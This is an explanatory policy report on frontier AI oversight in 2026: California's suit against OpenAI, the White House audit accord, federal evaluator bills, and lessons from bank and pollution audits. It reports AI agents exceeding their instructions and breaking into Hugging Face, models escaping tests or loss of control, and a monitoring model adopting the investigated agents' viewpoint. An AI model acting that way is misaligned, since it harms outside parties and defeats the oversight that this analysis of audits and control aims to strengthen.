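In mid-November, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state blames the break-in on the lack of safeguards. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but California also has older laws against deceptive business practices, so the case may not test the new statute. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

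The lawsuit may make developers more cautious about what they publish. OpenAI volunteered its account of the missed warnings in August, and the state could now use that account against it. In September, Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' own safety warnings, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. SB 53 does not contain the safe harbour from liability that Kolt and colleagues had proposed.

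There are no official figures yet on how well the reporting system works. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report annually on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The Department of Technology must also advise by then on whether to change which companies and models the law covers. Both annual reports must combine and anonymise the information. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so officials may have to omit much of the detail to avoid identifying them. A low number of incidents would also be hard to interpret, since the break-in at Hugging Face itself may not have met the definition.

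## The White House accord and the federal bills on outside evaluators

California's legislators dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 in 2025 to reduce opposition. A year later, the White House, the largest developers and members of both parties in Congress all said they wanted outside evaluators to check the companies' safety work. They still disagree about who should choose the evaluators, what the evaluators should look for and what the government may do about a bad result.

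### The four layers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

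1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

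OpenAI's handling of the alert on 27 June shows how this might work. An internal team could have asked why staff let the test continue, an outside auditor could have pointed out that OpenAI had no clear rule for stopping a test, and directors could have insisted on one. But the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks after the alert, and auditors and boards rarely work that fast.

The accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The June executive order had not covered models that exceed their instructions, and the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta over the summer probably explain the addition.

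On 3 December, officials met the companies again, with SpaceX in xAI's place, and the White House announced deadlines. CNA reported that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor who starts on 31 December may therefore have no minimum standard to check the company against for a month.

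### What the accord leaves open

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review pointed out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop best practices, so they will be writing the criteria for their own audits.

Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, because the accord does not define independence or require the government to approve auditors. A company could hire a contractor under a strict confidentiality agreement, or give a body like METR the employee-level access that Anthropic agreed to in October. Either would seem to satisfy the third layer. Companies also do not have to publish the results, so the public may learn only that a company passed. If an auditor finds something serious, the accord does not specify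 what the board committee must do.

National Law Review still saw value in the arrangement. Banks and public companies already combine internal controls, independent testing and board oversight. A duty to have effective controls may also stay useful longer than a detailed technical rule. The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in October that voluntary rules could not last. He said there was "too much profit motive" and that a company that put safety first risked falling behind its competitors, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Anthropic gave much the same argument in February for dropping its promise to limit its own risks regardless of what competitors did. If a company as outspoken about safety as Anthropic could not keep that promise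 alone, a "morally binding" promise is unlikely to hold six competitors to anything expensive.

### How much an audit can establish

An audit can mean a week spent reading a company's documents or months spent inside its systems. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 so that readers could tell one kind from another:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status |
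|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less of the company's word | A fuller view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Few untested assumptions | Conclusions about the full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
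| 4 | The fewest untested assumptions | Ruling out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access at higher levels. Depending on the audit, this could include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices. An AI model could also summarise material that the company cannot share directly, but this carries a risk. When METR used a model to help it read transcripts at OpenAI, the model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents under investigation.

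Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, since a test of one model can miss dangers that come from the systems and people around it. The missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms were a problem of this kind. A level 1 auditor, relying mostly on what Anthropic knew, would probably have overlooked the problem. A level 2 auditor would have had a better chance of finding it, but only if they thought to ask how contractors accessed the models. The responsible staff had not noticed or understood the worst gaps that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, so an auditor who looks only for deception would miss the more likely problem.

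Under the proposal, auditors would also list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse if any of those assumptions stopped being true. They would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, return after a major release or incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

The proposal does more than the accord to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. A non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies could take away an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

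Some of the 48 listed contributors work for organisations that could win business if audits became compulsory, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Still, the proposal acknowledges the limits of auditing. Nobody can yet audit at the highest level, so a law requiring that level today would be impossible to comply with.

### The four bills compared

Four proposals would give outside evaluators a role in federal law. Anthropic wrote the AEGIS Act and showed it privately to legislators. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In the week of the accord's new deadlines, Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

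| Bill | Who assesses | Who pays | What companies publish | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The developer may, if the fee does not depend on the outcome | Safety plans and reports on new models | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| FRONTIER (July text) | Third-party auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The developer hires both; audit fees cannot depend on the result | Safety frameworks, model reports, and redacted audits and assessments | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
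| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Unclear | Unclear | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Presumably the government | Unclear, though its sponsors promise more transparency | The Commerce Secretary |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed on audits. It covers developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a third party each year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. This check alone would repeat a weakness of SB 53, because a company that promised little would pass easily. So developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate,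 including for models they only use internally.

At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer could not discuss a draft with the verifier first, as Anthropic did with METR in 2025, so officials would see the original list of problems. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy. If federal or participating state officials thought the developer had redacted too much, they could ask a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to compare the redactions with the full text.

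A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer and the developer had failed to act. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict. But they would also have to show independence from the AI industry while earning fees from the few developers large enough to need them. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expected its model to cure several diseases could use this definition to defend a very large risk, and the verifier would have to judge whether that expectation was credible.

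The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, called FRONTIER the strongest federal proposal until then. AVERI also wanted clearer audit provisions and wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

FRONTIER would also cover incidents that SB 53 does not, because the July text counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify. A developer would have 72 hours to report such an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

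If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the company could ask for a hearing and then go to court. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's June letter restricting Claude Fable 5 gave no specific reason.

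MONITOR and SAFE would give the government more control before anything goes wrong. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff (2026) had already called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and wanted a law to require them.

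SAFE would have the government's own evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release, so a model like Anthropic's Model 2 would be assessed even if the company never released it. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against outsiders, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills but criticise its timing. The Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start.

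Whether private or government evaluators would do better depends partly on whom each can hire. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough. The British AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview show that a government can build this expertise. Government evaluators also don't need developers as clients, but an administration that wants the industry to grow may pressure them. A private auditor with secure funding might find that pressure easier to resist.

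### Where the bills stand

None of the four is law. The July version of FRONTIER went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped at the time for a hearing in November and a vote on a wider AI package in December.

Trahan has since rewritten the bill. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the version she summarised on 19 November would override only weaker state laws, but its text had not been released a week later. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps to build new models with little human involvement.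 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. SAFE has one Republican supporter, Maloy. AEGIS was still a private draft in early November.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. In the next one, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is too few to override a veto without Republican votes, and Trump has resisted binding rules. Ted Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership in the House, is drafting another bill on testing and audits.

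### A threshold from California

AEGIS would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

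California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, already used these figures to define catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act had adopted them by July. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the draft bill takes language from California's recent laws.

In California, the figures help determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose, so a high threshold means that the public learns less. In AEGIS, they also determine when the government may intervene. Suppose that a company's agents broke into a hospital network, caused $200 million in damage and contributed to ten deaths. To stop the company from using the model, officials would have to show that an event more than five times as bad was imminent. They might succeed, because the test concerns future harm and an attack on one hospital is evidence about the next, but they would have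 to prove a prediction using evidence largely held by the developer. Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

FRONTIER's emergency power uses the same figures and also requires the danger to be imminent, so an objection to the figures applies to both bills. However, it covers a wider range of causes, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as theft and extortion by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

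### Whether companies should draft the rules

A company that drafts a bill decides which hazards the bill covers and how much proof a regulator needs, before any legislator has proposed a change. A month before the AEGIS draft became known, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other advocacy groups in a letter asking the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The groups argued that developers had not been fully open about loss of control over unreleased models. They also asked for compulsory, independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. Jacobs made the same point when she announced the SAFE outline, complaining that companies "write their own rules" while their models break out of tests (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,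 2026).

Anthropic replied to the Politico report that the draft followed the Advanced AI Framework it had published in June. The draft's ideas were therefore public, though its text was not. A spokesperson also stressed that the draft would require developers to test their models, be open about the findings and accept independent evaluation, and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". The draft would also bind Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than FRONTIER.

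Comparing AEGIS with FRONTIER helps to show where Anthropic's interests may have influenced the AEGIS draft. Both bills let developers pay outside assessors under similar conditions, and both give the assessors 72 hours to report an imminent danger. But AEGIS covers fewer causes of harm, and it requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it can stop a model. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary acts first and the company can challenge the order afterwards. AEGIS's evaluators would register with the department, whereas FRONTIER's verifiers would need a licence that the government could revoke. At least the first two differences make it harder to stop a model under AEGIS.

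Anthropic has a particular reason to want a judge involved, because the Commerce Department restricted its newest models in June. If AEGIS had been the only route then, officials would have had to convince a court that Amazon's jailbreak could soon cause a billion dollars in damage or dozens of casualties, and they would very likely have failed. That may have been the right result, but the same clause would protect a developer that was hiding a serious danger, at least until the department had enough evidence to go to court. FRONTIER's short provisional orders seem a better compromise because they let the government act quickly and then require it to justify its action.

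Anthropic's defence is also weak on state laws. In June the company wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". AEGIS would override certain state laws, including some in California, so it fits that position only if it counts as a strong law. The July version of FRONTIER would also have overridden state laws, but Trahan has since changed it. Neither MONITOR nor SAFE would displace stronger state laws.

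### OpenAI and the state audit bills

OpenAI also offered legislators a federal blueprint, published on 2 June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. It proposed what the company called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In September, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named auditing among the subjects on which large developers and safety advocates already agreed.

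Alex Bores, a New York legislator and prominent critic of the industry, doubts that the agreement is sincere. In September, he wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts, Axios reported. OpenAI responded in the same article that it was working on safeguards governments did not yet require, including its policy for reporting incidents, but a company's reports on its own incidents do not address the criticism about outside audits.

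Later that month OpenAI signed the accord, which includes a commitment to an external auditor. It could have done so honestly while opposing the state bills if it accepted audits in principle but feared a different rule in every state. But in the meantime, each state bill that fails leaves developers free to choose whether anyone audits them. Bores's accusation is only one critic's account. Lobbying records and the amendments OpenAI requested in Massachusetts would show whether it opposed all audits or only particular versions.

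## Evidence from bank risk models and pollution auditors

Under the White House accord, each developer can choose and pay the outside auditor who checks its safety controls. Nobody has measured how reliable such audits of AI companies are, because there have been so few. But economists have measured the reliability of reports in two similar arrangements. German banks estimated the risk of their own loans for their regulator, and Indian factories hired the firms that audited their pollution. Researchers could compare the banks' estimates with what happened to the loans, and the auditors' reports with independent pollution measurements.

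### German banks that rated their own loans

Regulators require banks to hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses when borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Until 2007, an ordinary company loan counted in full towards a German bank's capital requirement, however safe the borrower. New international rules, Basel II, then let banks use their own statistical models to estimate a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

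The supervisor had to approve each model. A bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model neither overpredicted nor underpredicted defaults. The bank also had to check the model against actual defaults every year. Of 1,603 German banks, only 45 large ones adopted the new system, but they made about half of the loans.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) uses the gradual way these 45 banks switched over. Each bank moved one portfolio of loans at a time, in an order agreed with the supervisor. During the transition, it estimated the default risk of all its loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for the portfolios it had already moved. The researchers compared the estimates with defaults over the following year, using central bank records of loans of at least €1.5 million, with nearly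 297,000 yearly observations from 2008 to 2012.

| Year | Estimate affected capital: predicted defaults | Estimate affected capital: actual defaults | Estimate did not affect capital: predicted defaults | Estimate did not affect capital: actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
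| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

For loans where the estimates affected capital requirements, the banks predicted too few defaults every year. In 2008 the actual default rate was twice the predicted rate. The financial crisis explains only part of this, because the predictions were still too low during the recovery. For the other loans, the same banks were nearly right in 2008 and predicted too many defaults afterwards.

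The two groups of loans could have differed in other ways, though banks moved the portfolios they knew best first, which should have made those predictions more accurate. The researchers also compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where one bank had moved its loan to the new system and the other had not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default, and estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected the bank's capital.

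The errors were also largest where a low estimate saved the most capital. Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a company with a 1 per cent chance of default. If it reports 0.5 per cent, about €3 million less of the loan counts towards its capital requirement. For a loan of the same size to a company with a 3 per cent chance of default, the same half-point reduction lowers the amount that counts by only about €800,000. Behn and colleagues found that banks underestimated defaults among the safer half of borrowers by about one percentage point more when the estimate affected capital. They found no significant difference among the riskier half.

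### What the banks seem to have known

Banks charged more interest on the loans they had reported as safer. The average rate was 8.9 per cent on loans in the new system and 7.7 per cent on the others. For the same company in the same year, the difference was between one and two percentage points. A bank that believed its own low estimate would have had less reason to charge extra, so the researchers concluded that banks knew about the higher risk and understated it to save capital.

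The interest rates are weaker evidence than the default figures. The researchers had to infer them from repayment patterns and company accounts, which they could do for only about 4 per cent of the observations. The comparison within the same company uses just 1,677 observations. A bank might also charge more for a loan with less collateral because it would lose more in a default, even if default were no more likely.

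The pattern of errors is better evidence of a motive, since there is no obvious reason for an honest mistake to be largest where it saved the most capital. The mismatch between reported risk and actual losses was worse under an advanced version of the system, in which banks estimated more of the inputs themselves. This is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that banks were stuck with rigid models the supervisor would not let them adjust.

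Banks' caution about models that still needed approval may account for some of the difference between the two groups. It would help explain why banks overpredicted defaults on the other loans, but not why their approved models predicted too few.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

The German supervisor relied on the banks' self-assessments. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has instead required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors, who measure air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

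But the plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more work. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit on average, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It included all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

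- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

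Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot) from their boilers. The engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings were in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant was within the limit.

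The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not due to better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent for the engineers.

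About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution again. Plants under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A difference of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre on one common measure of organic waste in water, at plants that discharged the waste without further treatment. The legal limit is 30 milligrams per litre. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

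The average effect depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the extreme readings genuine because those plants had polluted heavily before.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the ones furthest above it. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when a reading was less than 50 per cent above it. More honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants faced serious penalties. The White House accord sets no penalties, so honest assessments may do little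 to change developers' behaviour under it.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised them separately. The researchers expected the changes to work best together. Without repeat measurements, an assigned auditor could still take a bribe, and an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose their auditors. The results therefore offer little support for adopting only one of the changes, such as the ban on outcome-based fees in the AEGIS and FRONTIER bills.

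Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warned that results might weaken after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

### When governments do the auditing themselves

The Gujarat experiment kept private auditors and changed who chose and paid them. A government can also use its own staff as auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine mostly US industries, including aviation, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For each, it examines who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

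In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public bodies check the auditors. The researchers found that governments tend to do more of the work when four conditions apply:

- An accident could badly hurt people outside the industry.
- The risks are poorly understood.
- Checking the company's claims is expensive.
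- The audit involves sensitive information.

The number of companies also matters. A government can inspect a few nuclear operators itself more easily than every maker of radio devices.

Stein and colleagues concluded that governments should take part directly in the most sensitive AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle reviews of company governance, most security audits and simpler tests. The researchers would let a company choose its own auditor only if the risks were well understood and the test was standardised, whereas the accord lets companies choose before either condition is met.

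Public auditing of AI would need many more specialists. The researchers estimated that a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of staff. They counted about 1,800 people doing this work for US aviation and 1,200 for medical devices.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the other two studies because it describes who audits without measuring whether the audits work. Some of its scores are also crude, such as the measure of public concern, which the researchers based on a count of Google News results. The pattern shows what governments have chosen, and some of those choices may reflect history or politics as well as any judgment about safety.

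### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI developers have an incentive similar to that of the German banks. They assess their models using information that the regulator lacks, and a worrying result can lose them money or restrict what they can do. For instance, if a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the company may have to obtain an outside review.

The banks' errors were largest where a small understatement saved the most, and the Gujarat auditors reported implausibly many readings just under the limit. A regulator with little time should therefore look hardest at models that a developer places just below a threshold. Some of those ratings will be correct, and there are too few frontier models to detect a suspicious cluster statistically, as the researchers did with hundreds of plants.

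The bank study also shows that approving a method does not ensure accurate predictions. The German supervisor had approved the models and required annual checks, yet the predictions stayed too low for five years. A licensed verifier who approved a developer's risk assessment method would still have to compare the method's predictions with later events.

Regulators could also look for decisions that cost a company money and reveal what it believes, comparable to the banks' interest rates. Anthropic made such a decision publicly when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, but a company might keep others private, such as a limit on which of its staff may use a model.

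### Where the comparison breaks down

The German researchers could check risk estimates against thousands of defaults, but there have been no AI catastrophes against which to check developers' estimates. Suppose one developer puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a critic puts it at 5 per cent. The chance of ten years passing without one is 99 per cent if the developer is right, and still about 60 per cent if the critic is right. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to settle the dispute, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 50. A verbal rating such as Anthropic's "very low" is even harder to check.

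Repeat measurements would also be harder to interpret in AI. The auditors and engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, but AI has few standard methods for adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Two honest testers may get different results because one gave the model better tools or more time, or because the model recognised only one of the tests as a test. Paying auditors to match the results of a repeat test could discourage them from trying a new method that might find more.

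The engineers in Gujarat could also arrive unannounced, whereas AI testers need the company's help to access an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of such assessments.

Random assignment requires many auditors who can replace one another. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms audited the plants, but far fewer organisations can test a frontier model in depth. Those organisations would also need time to learn how each developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex industries an outside body could assign auditors for longer than a year, which would give them time to learn without letting the company choose them.

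Developers make some predictions that outsiders could check. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, asked about the following three months. If the company had asked for percentages and defined a test of success in advance, an auditor could have compared the answers with the result. Developers could also predict how many successful attacks an outside team will make on their monitoring. Repeating such comparisons over several models would show whether a company's staff tend to be too optimistic. They would reveal much less about how well staff judge the risk of a catastrophe, because they would only cover failures common enough to count.

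## When self-assessment can be believed and what outside audit adds

The German banks and the auditors in Gujarat had to report figures, which outsiders could later compare with actual defaults or a second reading. AI developers can often publish nothing, or publish a judgment that nobody can check against other evidence. According to an economic argument from 1981, a company should gain little by keeping quiet, because customers and officials would assume the worst. This argument fails for AI developers in several ways, and the reasons it fails show what would make a developer's own findings easier to believe.

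### Why silence should give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises "at least six apples" on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If a box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number. Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result the same year for a salesman who can withhold data but cannot falsify them.

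Four invented developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, sell AI models to hospitals. Incidents cost a hospital an average of $10,000 a year with Alder's model, $30,000 with Birch's, $50,000 with Cedar's and $70,000 with Dogwood's. Hospitals know these four figures, but not which developer each belongs to. Each hospital would pay $100,000 a year for a harmless model, and reduces its offer by the loss it expects from incidents.

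If all four developers keep quiet, hospitals expect the average loss of $40,000 and pay each of them $60,000. Alder can get $90,000 by proving its figure, so it publishes. That makes the remaining three look worse:

| Developers that have published | Average loss among the silent ones | Price a silent developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Alder | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Alder and Birch | $60,000 | $40,000 |
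| Alder, Birch and Cedar | $70,000 | $30,000 |

Once Alder has published, Birch can get $70,000 by publishing too, but only $50,000 by staying silent. Cedar then gets $50,000 if it publishes and $40,000 if it doesn't. Only Dogwood gains nothing by publishing, and by then hospitals can work out its figure anyway. If AI developers behaved like this, legislatures would not need disclosure laws.

### Where the argument fails

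Grossman assumes that buyers can check every claim for free. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but a patient cannot check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, mainly because it's unclear what "best" means. If hospitals could not check the developers' figures, Dogwood would also claim $10,000, and Alder's honest claim would be worthless. Anthropic's "very low" rating is more like the doctor's claim than the diamond's weight. Grossman suggests that a seller can offer a warranty when quality is hard to check but a breakdown is easy to see. A developer could promise to pay for any harm, but no company could pay for a catastrophe as large as those Anthropic's reports consider.

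The argument also assumes that the company knows its own hazard. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show what happens if it may never have looked. Suppose a hospital is dealing with a single developer, which could be any of the four kinds and has a 50 per cent chance of having tested its model. That makes eight equally likely cases:

- In four, the developer has not tested and has nothing to publish. The average loss is $40,000.
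- In two, it has found a loss of $10,000 or $30,000, and publishes.
- In two, it has found a loss of $50,000 or $70,000, and stays silent.

A hospital that sees no report expects a loss of about $47,000, the average of the six cases with no report, and pays about $53,000. Cedar would get only $50,000 by publishing and Dogwood $30,000, so both do better by not publishing and being mistaken for a company that never looked for hazards.

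Costs and penalties also discourage disclosure. Suppose all four developers have tested their models, but publishing exposes each to $25,000 in legal costs. Alder still publishes, because it would keep $65,000 after those costs, compared with $60,000 if it stayed silent. Birch would keep only $45,000, less than the $50,000 that hospitals now pay a silent developer, so it doesn't publish. Hospitals then cannot distinguish Birch from Dogwood, though Dogwood's model does more than twice the damage.

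Even when companies have every reason to publish, readers may not be suspicious enough of those that stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants could reveal or withhold a piece of information and others had to guess it. The first group revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many of the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Legislators rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent company knew.

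Readers also have limited time. Milgrom models a buyer who can take in only some of the data and finds that the seller reports the most favourable items. A developer that ran thirty tests could feature the best six without making a false statement. Milgrom's buyer assumes that every unreported result is no better than the worst reported one, which would be a sensible way to read a system card that does not list all the tests.

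### How a rule can reward not testing

If outsiders can't infer bad news from a company's silence, a legislature may want to make disclosure compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory disclosure reveals more of what companies know about their products' risks but gives them less reason to investigate those risks.

In the example with eight cases, a developer that tests and may keep the result private gets $90,000, $70,000 or, if the result is bad, the $53,000 that hospitals pay a company that discloses nothing. That averages about $67,000, or $13,000 more than without testing. If the developer must publish every result, it gets $90,000, $70,000, $50,000 or $30,000, an average of $60,000. But hospitals then know that a silent developer has not tested, and they pay it $60,000 too, so testing costs the company money without raising what it gets on average. In Polinsky and Shavell's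 fuller model, a company that must publish still benefits somewhat from testing because it can adjust its price, but it benefits less than a company that can keep results private.

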